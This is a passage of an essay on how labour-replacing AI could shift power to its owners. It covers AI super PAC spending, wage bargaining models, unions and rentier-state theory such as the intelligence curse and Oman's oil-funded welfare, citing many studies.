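The side aligned with the industry lost, but it also spent less. By Gage's count, its super PACs spent $27.9 million, while those that wanted stricter rules or opposed the industry's power spent $44.4 million. Anthropic, itself an AI company, was one of the biggest donors on the winning side, giving $40 million to the parent organisation of one safety-minded network, Public First. The result is encouraging for people who want safety rules, but it doesn't show that voters' dislike of the people spending money is enough to defeat them, or that a side without money can win.

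The Democrats' landslide makes the results even harder to interpret. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and the Democrats it backed won, while the Republicans mostly lost. If money or AI policy had decided these races, party should have mattered less. Hashim also doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

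The industry's money may have been more effective in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written a bill to regulate AI. Bores lost his primary. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

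A campaign like this is also a warning to other politicians. If a hundred members of Congress drop their plans for AI regulation because they don't want to face a campaign like the one against Bores, the industry will have got what it wanted, even though this won't show up in a count of election wins and losses. But the warning works only if politicians expect the money to beat them, and Hashim thinks they will fear the money less after November.

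The advertisements suggest that the donors were trying to secure allies in office whichever party won, rather than change anyone's mind about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat for fighting back against MAGA, Donald Trump's political movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

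These sums were also tiny for the donors. Anthropic's $40 million was about a hundredth of 1 percent of the company's value in February. An owner with a trillion dollars could spend a thousand times as much and keep 96 percent of the fortune. Nobody has tried that, and it might backfire. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, The Intercept, 2026) found that AI super PACs changed their tactics before election day because of a backlash in both parties.

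Lobbying attracts less attention than advertising and continues between elections. Carvalho cites several studies finding that wealthy Americans already have far more influence over policy than the middle class or the poor. This influence is hard to measure because rich and middle-class people often want the same things. Carvalho also expects AI companies to gain new bargaining power. If people lost their jobs, governments would collect less income tax just as more people needed support, and would have to agree on new taxes with the AI industry. The industry could then ask for a say in how governments spent the money.

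### Control of what people read and hear

Owners can also try to change what voters want. A newspaper owner can do this only through articles that everyone can read and criticise. ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, answers each person privately and differently. If a company made its model slightly favour one party, users would find the bias hard to notice and even harder to prove.

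Competition helps here, because people who distrust one chatbot can use another, and researchers can ask several the same questions. It helps much less if all the owners want the same thing, such as lower taxes on capital. The midterms offer a small piece of evidence that owning a popular medium is not enough to win elections. Musk owns X, one of the world's largest social networks, but Hashim describes him as one of the biggest losers of election night.

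### Refusing service

The AI strike that Carvalho describes could hit a single firm as well as a country. If an insurer had replaced 900 of its 1,000 claims handlers with one company's AI and the supplier cut it off, claims would pile up until the insurer found another way to process them. Hiring and training 900 people could take a year, so a supplier with no competitors could demand large concessions. If the insurer could switch to a rival's model in two weeks, the supplier could threaten only two weeks of disruption. The insurer could ignore the threat if it already ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

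Competition would therefore weaken this form of power much more than it would weaken lobbying, and Carvalho accepts that the power would disappear if advanced AI were cheap to build and run anywhere. It would be strongest if all the suppliers acted together, which they might do if a government told them to. A country without its own data centres would then have little protection, because it would have nowhere to run even a free model. Carvalho adds that a company could quietly supply a disfavoured customer with AI agents that work badly instead of openly refusing to supply it, and the customer might never find out why its business was failing.

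An AI company could also act faster than a union. Thousands of workers have to agree to a strike and lose pay while it lasts, whereas a chief executive can cut off one customer in an afternoon and lose only that customer's fees. One businessman has already made a similar decision during a foreign war. In September 2022, Ukraine wanted to use Musk's Starlink satellite network to guide an attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea. Musk refused to turn on coverage there, and has said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war.

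### Private force

An owner's last resort is force. According to Winters's history of oligarchy, rich people once had to defend their property with their own weapons and soldiers, and most stopped when states began to do it for them. Wealthy people today hire bodyguards, but they rely on courts and police to protect their company shares, which bodyguards cannot defend.

Private forces have usually struggled without a state behind them. In July 1892, the Carnegie Steel Company sent about 300 agents of the Pinkerton detective agency to retake its mill at Homestead, Pennsylvania, from workers it had locked out. The workers beat them in a day-long battle. The company got its mill back only after the governor sent thousands of state militiamen.

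Armed robots would not surrender or sympathise with the people on the other side, so a company that owned enough of them would be much harder to resist than the Pinkertons were. A government could buy its own robots and forbid companies to own them, but governments do not always want to stop a company from using force. In the early nineteenth century, the English East India Company had an army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India under a charter from Parliament. Parliament ended the company's rule only in 1858, after a huge rebellion.

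## How workers would lose bargaining power

Most people have more leverage over their employer than over any other company, because their employer would lose something if they left. Premise 3 is that labour-replacing AI would take this leverage away. Workers could lose much of it before AI replaces anyone, because an employer that could manage without a worker can pay her less while she still works there.

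### A model of wage bargaining

Economists often treat a wage as a bargain in which each side has a *fallback*, meaning what it gets if the two fail to agree. Suppose a translator does work worth $100 an hour to an agency. Without an agreement, she could earn $30 an hour elsewhere, and the agency could make $20 an hour by giving the work to a slower freelancer. Together they would get $50 an hour without an agreement and $100 with one, a gain of $50. If they split the gain evenly, she earns her fallback plus $25, or $55 an hour.

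In general, if $y$ is what the worker produces, $f$ is the firm's fallback, $b$ is the worker's fallback and $\beta$ is her share of the gain, the wage is

$$w = b + \beta(y - f - b).$$

If AI became good enough for the agency to make $60 an hour without her, the gain from agreeing would shrink to $10 and her wage would fall to $35. She would do the same work as before, and the agency might never buy the AI, because the threat of buying it is enough to lower her wage. If the agency could make $70 without her, there would be nothing left to bargain over. She would earn $30, the same as elsewhere, and the agency would lose nothing if she left.

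| | Worker produces | Firm's fallback | Worker's fallback | Gain from agreeing | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $20 | $30 | $50 | $55 |
| AI could do the job, but worse | $100 | $60 | $30 | $10 | $35 |
| AI improves further | $100 | $70 | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Rival agencies have the AI too | $100 | $60 | $10 | $30 | $25 |
| AI also helps the worker | $140 | $60 | $30 | $50 | $55 |

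The last two rows add changes in the translator's own fallback and her productivity. Other agencies can buy the same AI, which would probably lower her fallback, although money she could live on without working, such as a basic income, would raise it. AI could also make her more productive. If she used it to produce $140 an hour, she would earn $55 again, even though the agency's fallback had tripled. If her own fallback stays fixed, her wage depends on how much more the agency makes with her than without her, and labour-replacing AI would shrink that difference to almost nothing.

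Workers do better when employers compete for them. If a second agency wanted the translator as much as the first, they could bid her wage up to $80, where either would do just as well without her. Once both could make $60 by using AI instead, the bidding would stop at $40. Competition can get her a larger share of the gain from agreeing, but AI would still shrink that gain.

AI might also reduce the number of employers. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which people are still better at individual tasks, but AI becomes so good at coordination that very large AI firms can undercut firms staffed by people. When the last human-staffed firms close, wages fall abruptly to what people could get outside these jobs. Even an employer with a small share of output can hold up wages, so its closure can lower them disproportionately.

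### Whether the threat already lowers wages

Leduc and Liu (2024) built the threat of automation into a model of the business cycle. In a boom, workers would normally win large raises, but firms' threat to automate also becomes stronger, which holds wages down. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found in US survey data that the threat lowered pay in jobs that were easier to automate, even where firms had not adopted the technology.

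In the most detailed recent test, *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) estimates that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each extra euro they bring in. It then examines whether employers kept more of that euro in districts whose mix of industries made robots a bigger threat between 1998 and 2018. To separate the effect of robots from that of local economic conditions, it uses the spread of robots in six other European countries.

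On average, the threat made no measurable difference. But in East German districts with weak unions, one more car-industry robot per 1,000 workers increased employers' power over people who did routine tasks. The estimate implies that a typical routine worker's pay fell from about 77 cents of each extra euro they brought in to 75. Where unions were strong, the effect was about a tenth as large and could have been zero. The result supports the bargaining model, but it appears only after splitting the data by region, union strength and type of work, which makes it more likely that one group will stand out by chance.

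Arnoud found the opposite pattern in the United States, where the threat of automation lowered wages more in places with stronger unions. The simple model predicts that workers with more bargaining power lose more when the firm's fallback improves. If the fallback rises by $40 an hour, a worker who gets half of the gain loses $20 an hour, while one who gets a fifth loses $8. German unions mostly negotiate for a whole industry in a region, which may be why one firm's ability to automate matters less there.

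Evidence on AI itself is thinner. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) compares American occupations and finds that wages grew 6.5 percentage points less for each one-unit rise in an index of exposure to AI. Employment growth showed no clear relationship with exposure, as one would expect if the threat of replacement lowered pay before anyone lost a job. But wages in the same occupations were already growing 3.9 points less per unit between 2015 and 2019, so more than half of the gap seems to predate generative AI.

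Workers who expect AI to automate their jobs may also ask for less. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026) reports a Google DeepMind-supported survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. It asked employed people how large a guaranteed income they would need to quit their jobs. Those who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept less, by 2 to 4 percent of salary for each standard deviation (a measure of spread) in how threatened they felt. Jacobs notes that pessimists might both expect automation and accept worse terms, so the fear may not be the cause. Willingness to quit for less money also does not show that workers would accept lower pay to stay.

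Some studies of earlier technology are more encouraging. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed Dutch workers from 2009 to 2020. People whose tasks robots could do earned less and were less likely to have a job, but other workers gained. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, calculate that the falling labour share contributed 16 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages in all twelve rich countries they examined. Their model assumes a competitive economy, so it leaves out bargaining. Still, in the terms used for the translator's wage, past machines seem to have raised what most people produced by more than they raised employers' fallbacks. That could continue for years, but it would end once AI could do nearly every job alone.

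### Strikes and unions

A union gives workers bargaining power mainly by leaving the employer with a worse alternative if negotiations fail. A translation agency can have colleagues cover for one translator who leaves, but it has to close if they all leave.

Suppose a company takes in $1 million a day after paying for materials, and pays $400,000 a day in wages. A complete strike costs it $600,000 a day, because it loses the income but saves the wages. If AI could keep half of the business running at little cost, the company would lose $500,000 a day in a strike and save $400,000 in wages, so the strike would cost it only $100,000 a day. It would still be better off with its workers, but it could hold out six times as long for the same total loss. If AI could keep 60 percent of the business running, the strike would cost the company nothing, because the wages it saved would equal the income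 it lost.

Employers already use technology simpler than AI to limit the effect of strikes. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim et al., 2026) reviews 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. Amazon could send orders to other sites during a strike and used its gig-work app, Amazon Flex, to find replacement drivers. Boston University's online learning system held much of the striking teachers' course material, which made it easier for others to take over their classes.

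The same study describes technology that helps employers stop unions from forming. Leaked documents showed that Amazon used staff turnover, safety violations and calls to human resources to rank its Whole Foods shops by how likely they were to unionise. During a campaign at a warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, the company sent anti-union messages through the app employees needed for work. Reiber and colleagues support unions and deliberately left out employers' side, and one of them helped organise the Boston University campaign. Their cases show what employers can do but not how often these methods work. Workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in New York won their union election in 2022 despite such tactics, but had no first contract by the time of the study.

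Automation has also weakened unions without anyone trying to break them. Anelli and colleagues found that, across 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018, union membership fell more in regions with greater exposure to robots. Most of the fall happened because jobs moved from unionised industries to less unionised ones. Membership did not clearly fall within the industries that adopted robots. *Unions and robots* finds a similar decline in the United States between 2004 and 2014, but argues that robots made skilled workers more productive, so they gave up more by spending time on union activity. Those workers would have had more leverage as individuals, which labour-replacing AI would not give them.

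Recent American figures show no obvious effect of AI on union success. Bloomberg Government's *Unionizing Set to Fall Due to Economic, Political Headwinds* (2026) reports that union elections fell from 1,938 in 2024 to 1,372 in 2025, and attributes the drop to the economy and a more hostile federal government. The Center for American Progress reports that unions won 69.8 percent of these elections, down from over 72 percent in 2023 but up from 65 percent in 2020. But win rates are a poor guide to workers' strength, because unions tend not to hold elections they expect to lose.

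### Organising people whose jobs are disappearing

Fear of AI might push people into unions or keep them out. Byambasuren cites a study by Golin and Rauh in which Americans who feared losing their jobs to automation were more likely to say they would join a union. But Charles, Johnson and Tadjfar found that import competition, which like AI lets customers do without local workers, discouraged American workers from organising. Direct competition reduced the raise they could expect a union to win, and competition elsewhere in the economy made it riskier to annoy an employer because losing a job did more harm. AI could discourage organising in both ways at once.

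The workers most exposed to AI already have a weak bargaining position. Allwork.Space's *Union contracts emerge as one of workers' strongest AI protections* (2026) reports that unions represented 11.2 percent of American workers in 2025, with some of the lowest rates in computer and finance jobs.

An essay in The New Republic argues that AI is producing a class of people who cannot unionise because their roles vanish before they start to see themselves as a group. Unlike steelworkers, who shared a trade and a workplace, a laid-off paralegal and a laid-off programmer have no common workplace or employer. Their professions also stop recruiting, so fewer young people join who might organise later. The essay offers no data on organising, and screenwriters have gone on strike even though they often work alone. But its point about timing matters because people can't strike against a company that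 no longer employs them.

Many jobs may disappear without a dispute. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) describes a report from the union that represents nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University. The union says the university is using AI to shrink its workforce through "passive automation", without mass layoffs. This is the union's account, but the strategy would make sense for any employer that wanted to avoid a strike. If 5 percent of the staff leave each year and the employer does not replace them, about 40 percent of the jobs will be gone after ten years without any dismissals.

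### Limits that workers have won

Workers who still have leverage can use it to write rules about AI into their contracts. American screenwriters made AI a central issue in their 2023 strike. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the resulting agreement as protecting writers' authorship and the work reserved for union members, while letting writers use AI if they want to. The agreement did not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. The paper also describes clauses that require journalists to oversee anything AI helps to produce, and a national agreement in Spain that calls for understandable information about AI used in hiring, evaluation, promotion and dismissal.

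In the United States, workers with a union contract have a say over new technology, while others may be on their own, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Lauren McFerran, who leads the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, calls federal progress "baby steps" and blames massive lobbying budgets.

Even union contracts do not always cover the workers who most need protection. Equitable Growth (2026) found that contract terms on automated management and surveillance were most common in sectors such as finance, construction and the Postal Service, while workers reported the most exposure to these tools in other sectors. Contracts also expire. The writers won their terms because studios could not make new shows without them, and they would need similar leverage to renew those terms. If a studio could get equally good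 scripts from AI, it could wait for the contract to run out.

A contract that protects pay can also speed up replacement. Suppose the translator's union holds her wage at $55, so the agency keeps $45 of the $100 she produces. The agency will want to replace her once AI lets it make more than $45 without her. At a lower wage, it would have kept her until it could make $70 without her. *Automation and occupational wage trends*, an OECD paper, finds some evidence that wide union coverage has protected pay in jobs that machines can do, but has increasingly reduced the number of those jobs. To protect both pay and jobs, a union has to restrict the use of AI as well as set wages.

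Some rules apply whether or not workers have leverage at a particular firm. A 2021 Spanish law, for example, requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind any algorithm that affects working conditions or who keeps their job. Workers still need leverage, or a court, to act on what they learn.

People might bargain over information instead of labour. Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and artists to form groups that negotiate with AI companies over the use of their work and withhold it from companies that will not pay. They ask governments to confirm that this would not break competition law, which normally stops sellers from agreeing on terms together. Such groups could have leverage while AI companies needed new material from people, but they would lose it if AI learned mainly from its own attempts at problems. Most people also do not produce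 information that a company would miss.

### Whether firms need customers

Companies need customers, so a common objection to premise 3 is that they would not put everyone out of work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why this need gives individual workers little protection.

Suppose ten companies sell to the same population. One of them replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year with AI that costs $30,000, saving $20,000. The worker then spends $30,000 less at the ten companies, but only a tenth of that loss falls on her former employer. The employer comes out $17,000 ahead, while its nine rivals lose $27,000 between them. If every company replaces 100 workers, each saves $2 million and loses $3 million in sales. They can all foresee this, but each does better by automating, whatever the others do.

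Customers have leverage as a group but hardly any as individuals. A worker cannot save her job by threatening to stop shopping, because her employer would barely notice the lost sales. A boycott by millions of people would hurt companies, but it is as hard to organise as a strike, and people still have to buy food.

A single company that served the whole market would bear the whole loss in sales, so it would have more reason to hold back from replacing workers. But the formulas in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model imply that even a monopolist holds back only while AI is expensive, so a few owners who controlled everything would not necessarily look after their customers. If AI cost $5,000 a year instead of $30,000, each replacement would save $45,000 and cost the ten companies $30,000 in sales, so they would gain even if they all acted as one. The need for customers might slow the use of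 mediocre, costly AI, but it would do little to slow AI that was much cheaper than people.

Owners would also disagree about how much they need customers. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models an economy in which people buy necessities first and luxuries with any money left. AI eliminates the skilled middle class, so the makers of luxuries lose their market. These makers want the government to support people's incomes, but the makers of necessities don't want to pay for this support because they sell just as much without it.

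In one numerical version of the model, everybody can afford ten products, and each product earns its maker a profit of $8 million. A 50 percent tax on profits, shared out equally, would let everybody afford fifteen products. The first ten makers would each keep $4 million instead of $8 million, and another five would each earn $4 million instead of nothing. The first ten would lose $40 million in total, while the other five would gain $20 million, so the first ten could outspend them on lobbying. Saint-Paul concludes that if owners compete to buy influence in this way, there will be no redistribution. A luxury maker who decided policy alone would choose payments just large enough for people to buy his product.

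Saint-Paul assumes that the owners are too few for their own purchases to matter. Drago and Laine reject that assumption in *The Intelligence Curse*, arguing that powerful people and companies could trade with one another in land, energy, computing power and robots. A mine could sell copper to a robot maker, which could sell robots to a power company, which could sell electricity to the mine. All three would have paying customers, and this trade could serve whatever their owners wanted, such as more territory, better security or a colony on Mars. Ordinary people would have no part in it as workers or shoppers.

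This would happen gradually. Drago and Laine expect café chains and marketing firms to become irrelevant while landlords and energy companies make more money than ever. During the change, businesses that sell to the public would have good reason to defend people's incomes and might be useful allies for workers. But they would be losing sales, and therefore money for lobbying, just as their customers most needed help.

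## Why governments provide for people, and what happens if their work is not needed

Workers who lost their leverage over employers could still turn to their government. Premise 4 is that they would lose their leverage there too, because governments provide for people mainly when they need something from them. Whether this is true depends on why rulers began to share money and power, and which of those reasons would disappear if nobody needed most people's work.

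### The vote as protection against revolution

States have existed for about five thousand years, and for nearly all of that time a small elite ran them. Then, during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most Western countries gave the vote to people who owned little or nothing, who used it to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich allowed this to prevent a revolution.

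The rich would have lost less by paying people to stay calm than by giving up power, but people have little reason to trust a promise of payments that the rich can break once the danger has passed. Suppose a country has 80 poor people, who earn $10,000 a year each, and 20 rich people, who earn $110,000 each. The government can tax income at up to 40 percent, because at higher rates everyone would switch to work that it cannot tax. If it taxes at 40 percent and shares the money equally among all 100 people, each poor person ends up with $18,000. A revolution would destroy 60 percent of the economy, but the poor would own the rest and get $15,000 a year each.

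The poor would therefore choose permanent transfers over a revolution, and a revolution over their present incomes. If they are organised enough to revolt in only one year out of four, the rich will pay them in those years and stop in the others. The poor can then expect an average of $12,000, so they do better to revolt while they can. Giving them the vote prevents this, because they are the majority and can set the tax every year. If they could revolt in nine years out of ten, they could expect $17,200 without the vote, and transfers alone would be enough to prevent a revolution.

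In this model, the elite gives money to people who are nearly always dangerous and shares power only with those who are sometimes dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state long before its elite gave up control of the government. Britain and France had much weaker socialist parties but extended the vote earlier.

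The British record fits the theory fairly well. Years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, described its aim as "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Rioting in Hyde Park in July 1866 helped bring about the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Redistribution followed. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

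Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that the elite extended the vote because they had come to believe in equality. They point out that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, but Sweden and Germany became full democracies only after the First World War. They also don't think British politicians were mainly looking for new voters, since the Conservatives passed the 1867 act and lost the next election. They find little sign that the British middle class wanted workers to vote.

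Acemoglu and Robinson do accept that changing values mostly explain why British women got the vote. Suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they did not seriously threaten a revolution. A large group can therefore gain political power without threatening one. But Acemoglu and Robinson point out that votes for women did not threaten to move much money from the rich to the poor, whereas votes for people living on transfers would.

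### Soldiers, schools and taxes

Fear of revolt may not have been the main reason. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of theories about democracy's rise, considers it unlikely, partly because countries with more privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but still needed NATO's air force to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi. The evidence about guns is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, because the crowds they describe frightened governments more with riots and strikes than with guns.

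von Knebel gives more weight to war. Governments that wanted huge numbers of men to risk their lives had to offer them something, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Wars were also expensive, and people who had to pay higher taxes demanded a say in return. This explanation is hard to separate from fear of revolt. Germany became a full democracy in 1919, after a lost war had brought the country close to revolution.

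Governments also had an economic reason to provide schools. Industrial economies needed workers who could read, so educating the poor made the whole country richer. But von Knebel notes that the benefits took decades to arrive and were spread across all employers, so no single factory owner had much reason to pay for schools. The need for literate workers therefore explains governments' support for schools better than factory owners' support.

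*The Intelligence Curse* combines these reasons into a general explanation of why states came to treat people well. It draws on the historian Ian Morris's argument that each kind of economy favours a particular kind of society. Almost all farming societies had strict hierarchies. Industrial states did better with efficient markets, educated workers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs, and states without these fell behind. Drago and Laine agree that Enlightenment ideas mattered too, but think those ideas spread so far because they also made states stronger.

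The needs behind this good treatment would not all end at once.

| What rulers needed | What people got | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Peace at home | Votes and welfare | Automated police and surveillance that could stop any revolt |
| Large armies | Votes, often around wars | Weapons that need few soldiers |
| Skilled workers | Schools and public health | Labour-replacing AI |
| Taxes on wages | A say in how governments spend | Enough revenue from AI companies |

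Labour-replacing AI would directly end the need for skilled workers, and taxes on AI companies might replace taxes on wages. But governments would still need people to keep the peace and fight wars until they automated their police and armies. Premise 4 therefore does not follow from premise 1 alone, because a country could automate its offices and factories and still depend on human soldiers.

Inequality makes control of force more important because it gives both rich and poor more to gain or lose from who holds power. Von Knebel cites the political scientist Carles Boix, who argues that elites accept democracy more easily when incomes are fairly equal, because voters then have less reason to take much from them. If AI made incomes far more unequal, the rich would have more to lose from elections and, in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor would have more to gain from a revolution.

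### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine base their forecast on *rentier states*, which get most of their income from a resource rather than from taxing their people's work. The *resource curse* is economists' term for the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI would have a similar effect.

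1. Governments invest in people because people bring in revenue and can threaten the government's hold on power.
2. A government that lives on oil can get its revenue without an educated population. It pays for whatever it takes to get the oil out of the ground and onto ships, and has little reason to pay for more.
3. AI resembles oil because it takes immense amounts of capital, and a few companies and countries will probably control it.
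4. Once AI does the work, governments will live on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use their products. Schools and welfare will bring in no extra revenue, so governments will cut them.
5. People without wages or public services will be too weak to reverse the cuts.

They expect this curse to be stronger than the one that comes with oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and staff its army, and AI could do both. Oil states also have to prepare for a time when oil brings in less. Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries for this reason, and has tried to reform its treatment of women at the same time. A government that relied on AI for its income would not have to worry about running out of it.

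Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If company taxes rose to similar shares of revenue in other rich countries, it would be a sign that the curse was beginning.

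One of Drago and Laine's examples works only if votes no longer matter. They accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher to an AI, but say that nobody would have an incentive to fund the schools. Parents vote, however, so a government that wants to win elections has a reason to pay for teachers even if educated children will never pay tax. Drago and Laine partly agree, since they think a country probably has to be a democracy to escape the intelligence curse.

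They doubt that good institutions alone would be enough, because states compete. A study they cite, *Anarchy as Architect*, gives an ancient example. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could carry weapons made from it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later allowed states to arm much more of the population. Mass infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread out and economic inequality fell. If AI gives the advantage to states that spend little on their people, generous states may have to copy them or lose.

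How much this matters depends on how much providing for people slows growth. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, but one grows by 18 percent a year and the other by 20 percent because it spends nothing on people it does not need. After 20 years, the second country's economy is 40 percent larger than the first's. That could matter in a war, but many countries today are safe beside neighbours several times their size because of alliances, geography or nuclear weapons.

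*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is trying to gain power. It distinguishes the deliberate ways people control a state, such as elections, from the influence people have because the state cannot run without them. For example, police officers can refuse to attack a crowd, and officials can use their own judgement when a rule would do harm. Tax collection also depends on most people paying without being forced.

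AI could end this second kind of influence even if elections continue. A minister might ask an AI which law to pass, how to write it and what the existing law means, and a committee checking the decision might need another AI to understand it. Elected politicians would decide less and less. In this scenario they lose control along with everyone else, so there might be no lords.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled before AI could do most work, governments would still need people. This is a reason to doubt premise 1, but it does not show how governments would behave if they stopped needing people.

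### What rulers did with oil

Rentier states are the closest thing to a test, because their governments already get much of their income without most people's work. Some researchers expect rulers in these states to buy the public's loyalty with generous welfare, while others expect them to keep the money, because healthy, educated citizens would add little to their income and might organise against them. Eibl and Hertog (2023) show in *From Rents to Welfare* that both have happened.

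Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when each came under an autocrat who ruled for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money. Child mortality usually covers the first five years of life and infant mortality only the first, so using child mortality for both countries would make Equatorial Guinea look even worse.

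Oil alone did not lead Oman's rulers to spend money on their people. In 1968, a few years after oil was discovered, Sultan Said put 75 percent of the budget into defence and about 2 percent into health and education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". Rebels had taken up arms in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, angry that the country remained so poor while its oil income grew. By 1968 they wanted to overthrow the government, and by 1970 a second group was organising attacks in the rest of the country.

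That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Both Qaboos and the British thought development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Oil money allowed Qaboos to pay for this while still spending heavily on the army, which had defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976.

To test whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog looked at other oil-rich countries where an organised movement tried to take over the central government. They compared each with a statistical composite of countries that had followed a similar path but faced no such movement. Over the next 15 years, secondary school enrolment in the countries facing a movement was on average 15 percentage points higher than in their composites. They found no consistent gains in countries without oil, whose governments had less money to spend. They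 also found no consistent gains where rebels wanted independence for their own region, because better public services would not satisfy them.

The enrolment result depends on only nine oil-rich countries that faced such movements, and revolts do not break out at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect also seems to come from left-wing movements, which were the ones demanding redistribution. Violent repression also increased, whatever kind of movement a government faced, so rulers seem to have used welfare alongside force.

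Oman shows that people can get something from a government that does not need their work. The rebels changed how the government spent its money by threatening to overthrow it, not by going on strike in the oil fields. They won schools and clinics but no power, and Qaboos remained an absolute ruler until he died in 2020. This is close to the future that premise 5 describes, in which people live well on transfers and have no say.

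Eibl and Hertog expect welfare to last once a government has introduced it, because taking it away would give opponents a cause to rally around. Drago and Laine think rulers could always go back to repression, and that AI would help them spot almost any threat early. These views are compatible, because cutting welfare is risky for a ruler only as long as people are able to rally.

The size of the payments may matter too. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that sharing a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can trigger it. They also find that paying people directly works best. This result gives rulers a reason to be very generous only if they fear an uprising.

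When a government lives on oil revenue, people can also become less interested in what it does, because it is not spending their taxes. Brookings' *Two reasons why rentier states would adopt universal basic income* suggests paying the oil money to citizens and then taxing some of it back, so that they watch spending more closely. This could expose a lot of waste. In Chad, 99 percent of public health spending other than wages was lost before it did any good. But taxing people's work gives them leverage because the government needs the money they earn. Taxing back the oil payments would not give them that leverage, because the government could just keep the oil money.

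### Norway and the dispute over oil

Norway avoided the resource curse through good government. By the time it discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, reliable courts and a critical press. It saved much of the oil money in a public fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to the finance ministry, doubts that countries without these institutions could easily do the same.

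Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI has similar political effects, it should do the most damage in dictatorships and weak democracies, and established democracies have a good chance of coping.

However, Norway has always depended on its people's work. About 70 percent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country needs nurses, engineers and soldiers. Its example shows that a democracy can handle a large income from a resource, but not whether a democracy would last if the government needed nobody's work.

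Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Many oil states were dictatorships before anyone found oil there, so comparing them with other countries can be misleading. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time, as far back as 1800, and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic.

Michael Ross and a co-author replied that this was true only until the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. During the 1970s, oil became far more valuable and many governments took control of the industry. They say oil has been a clear obstacle to democracy since about 1980.

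The dispute continues, partly because the two sides use different statistical methods and partly because researchers define the political resource curse differently. Some mean that oil keeps dictators in power, others that it makes governments of every kind more stable. The timing Ross points to fits premise 4, because the harm began when oil money started going to governments instead of foreign firms. But he mainly claims that oil stops dictatorships from becoming democracies. There is less evidence that it destroys established democracies, although von Knebel cites work suggesting that oil-dependent democracies are more likely to return to authoritarian rule.

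### People whose work nobody needs today

Rich countries already support many people whose work the economy does not need. Trammell and Ho point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) that nearly all rich countries make large transfers to the poorest, to disabled people and above all to the elderly. They see no law of nature that would stop these transfers from continuing indefinitely.

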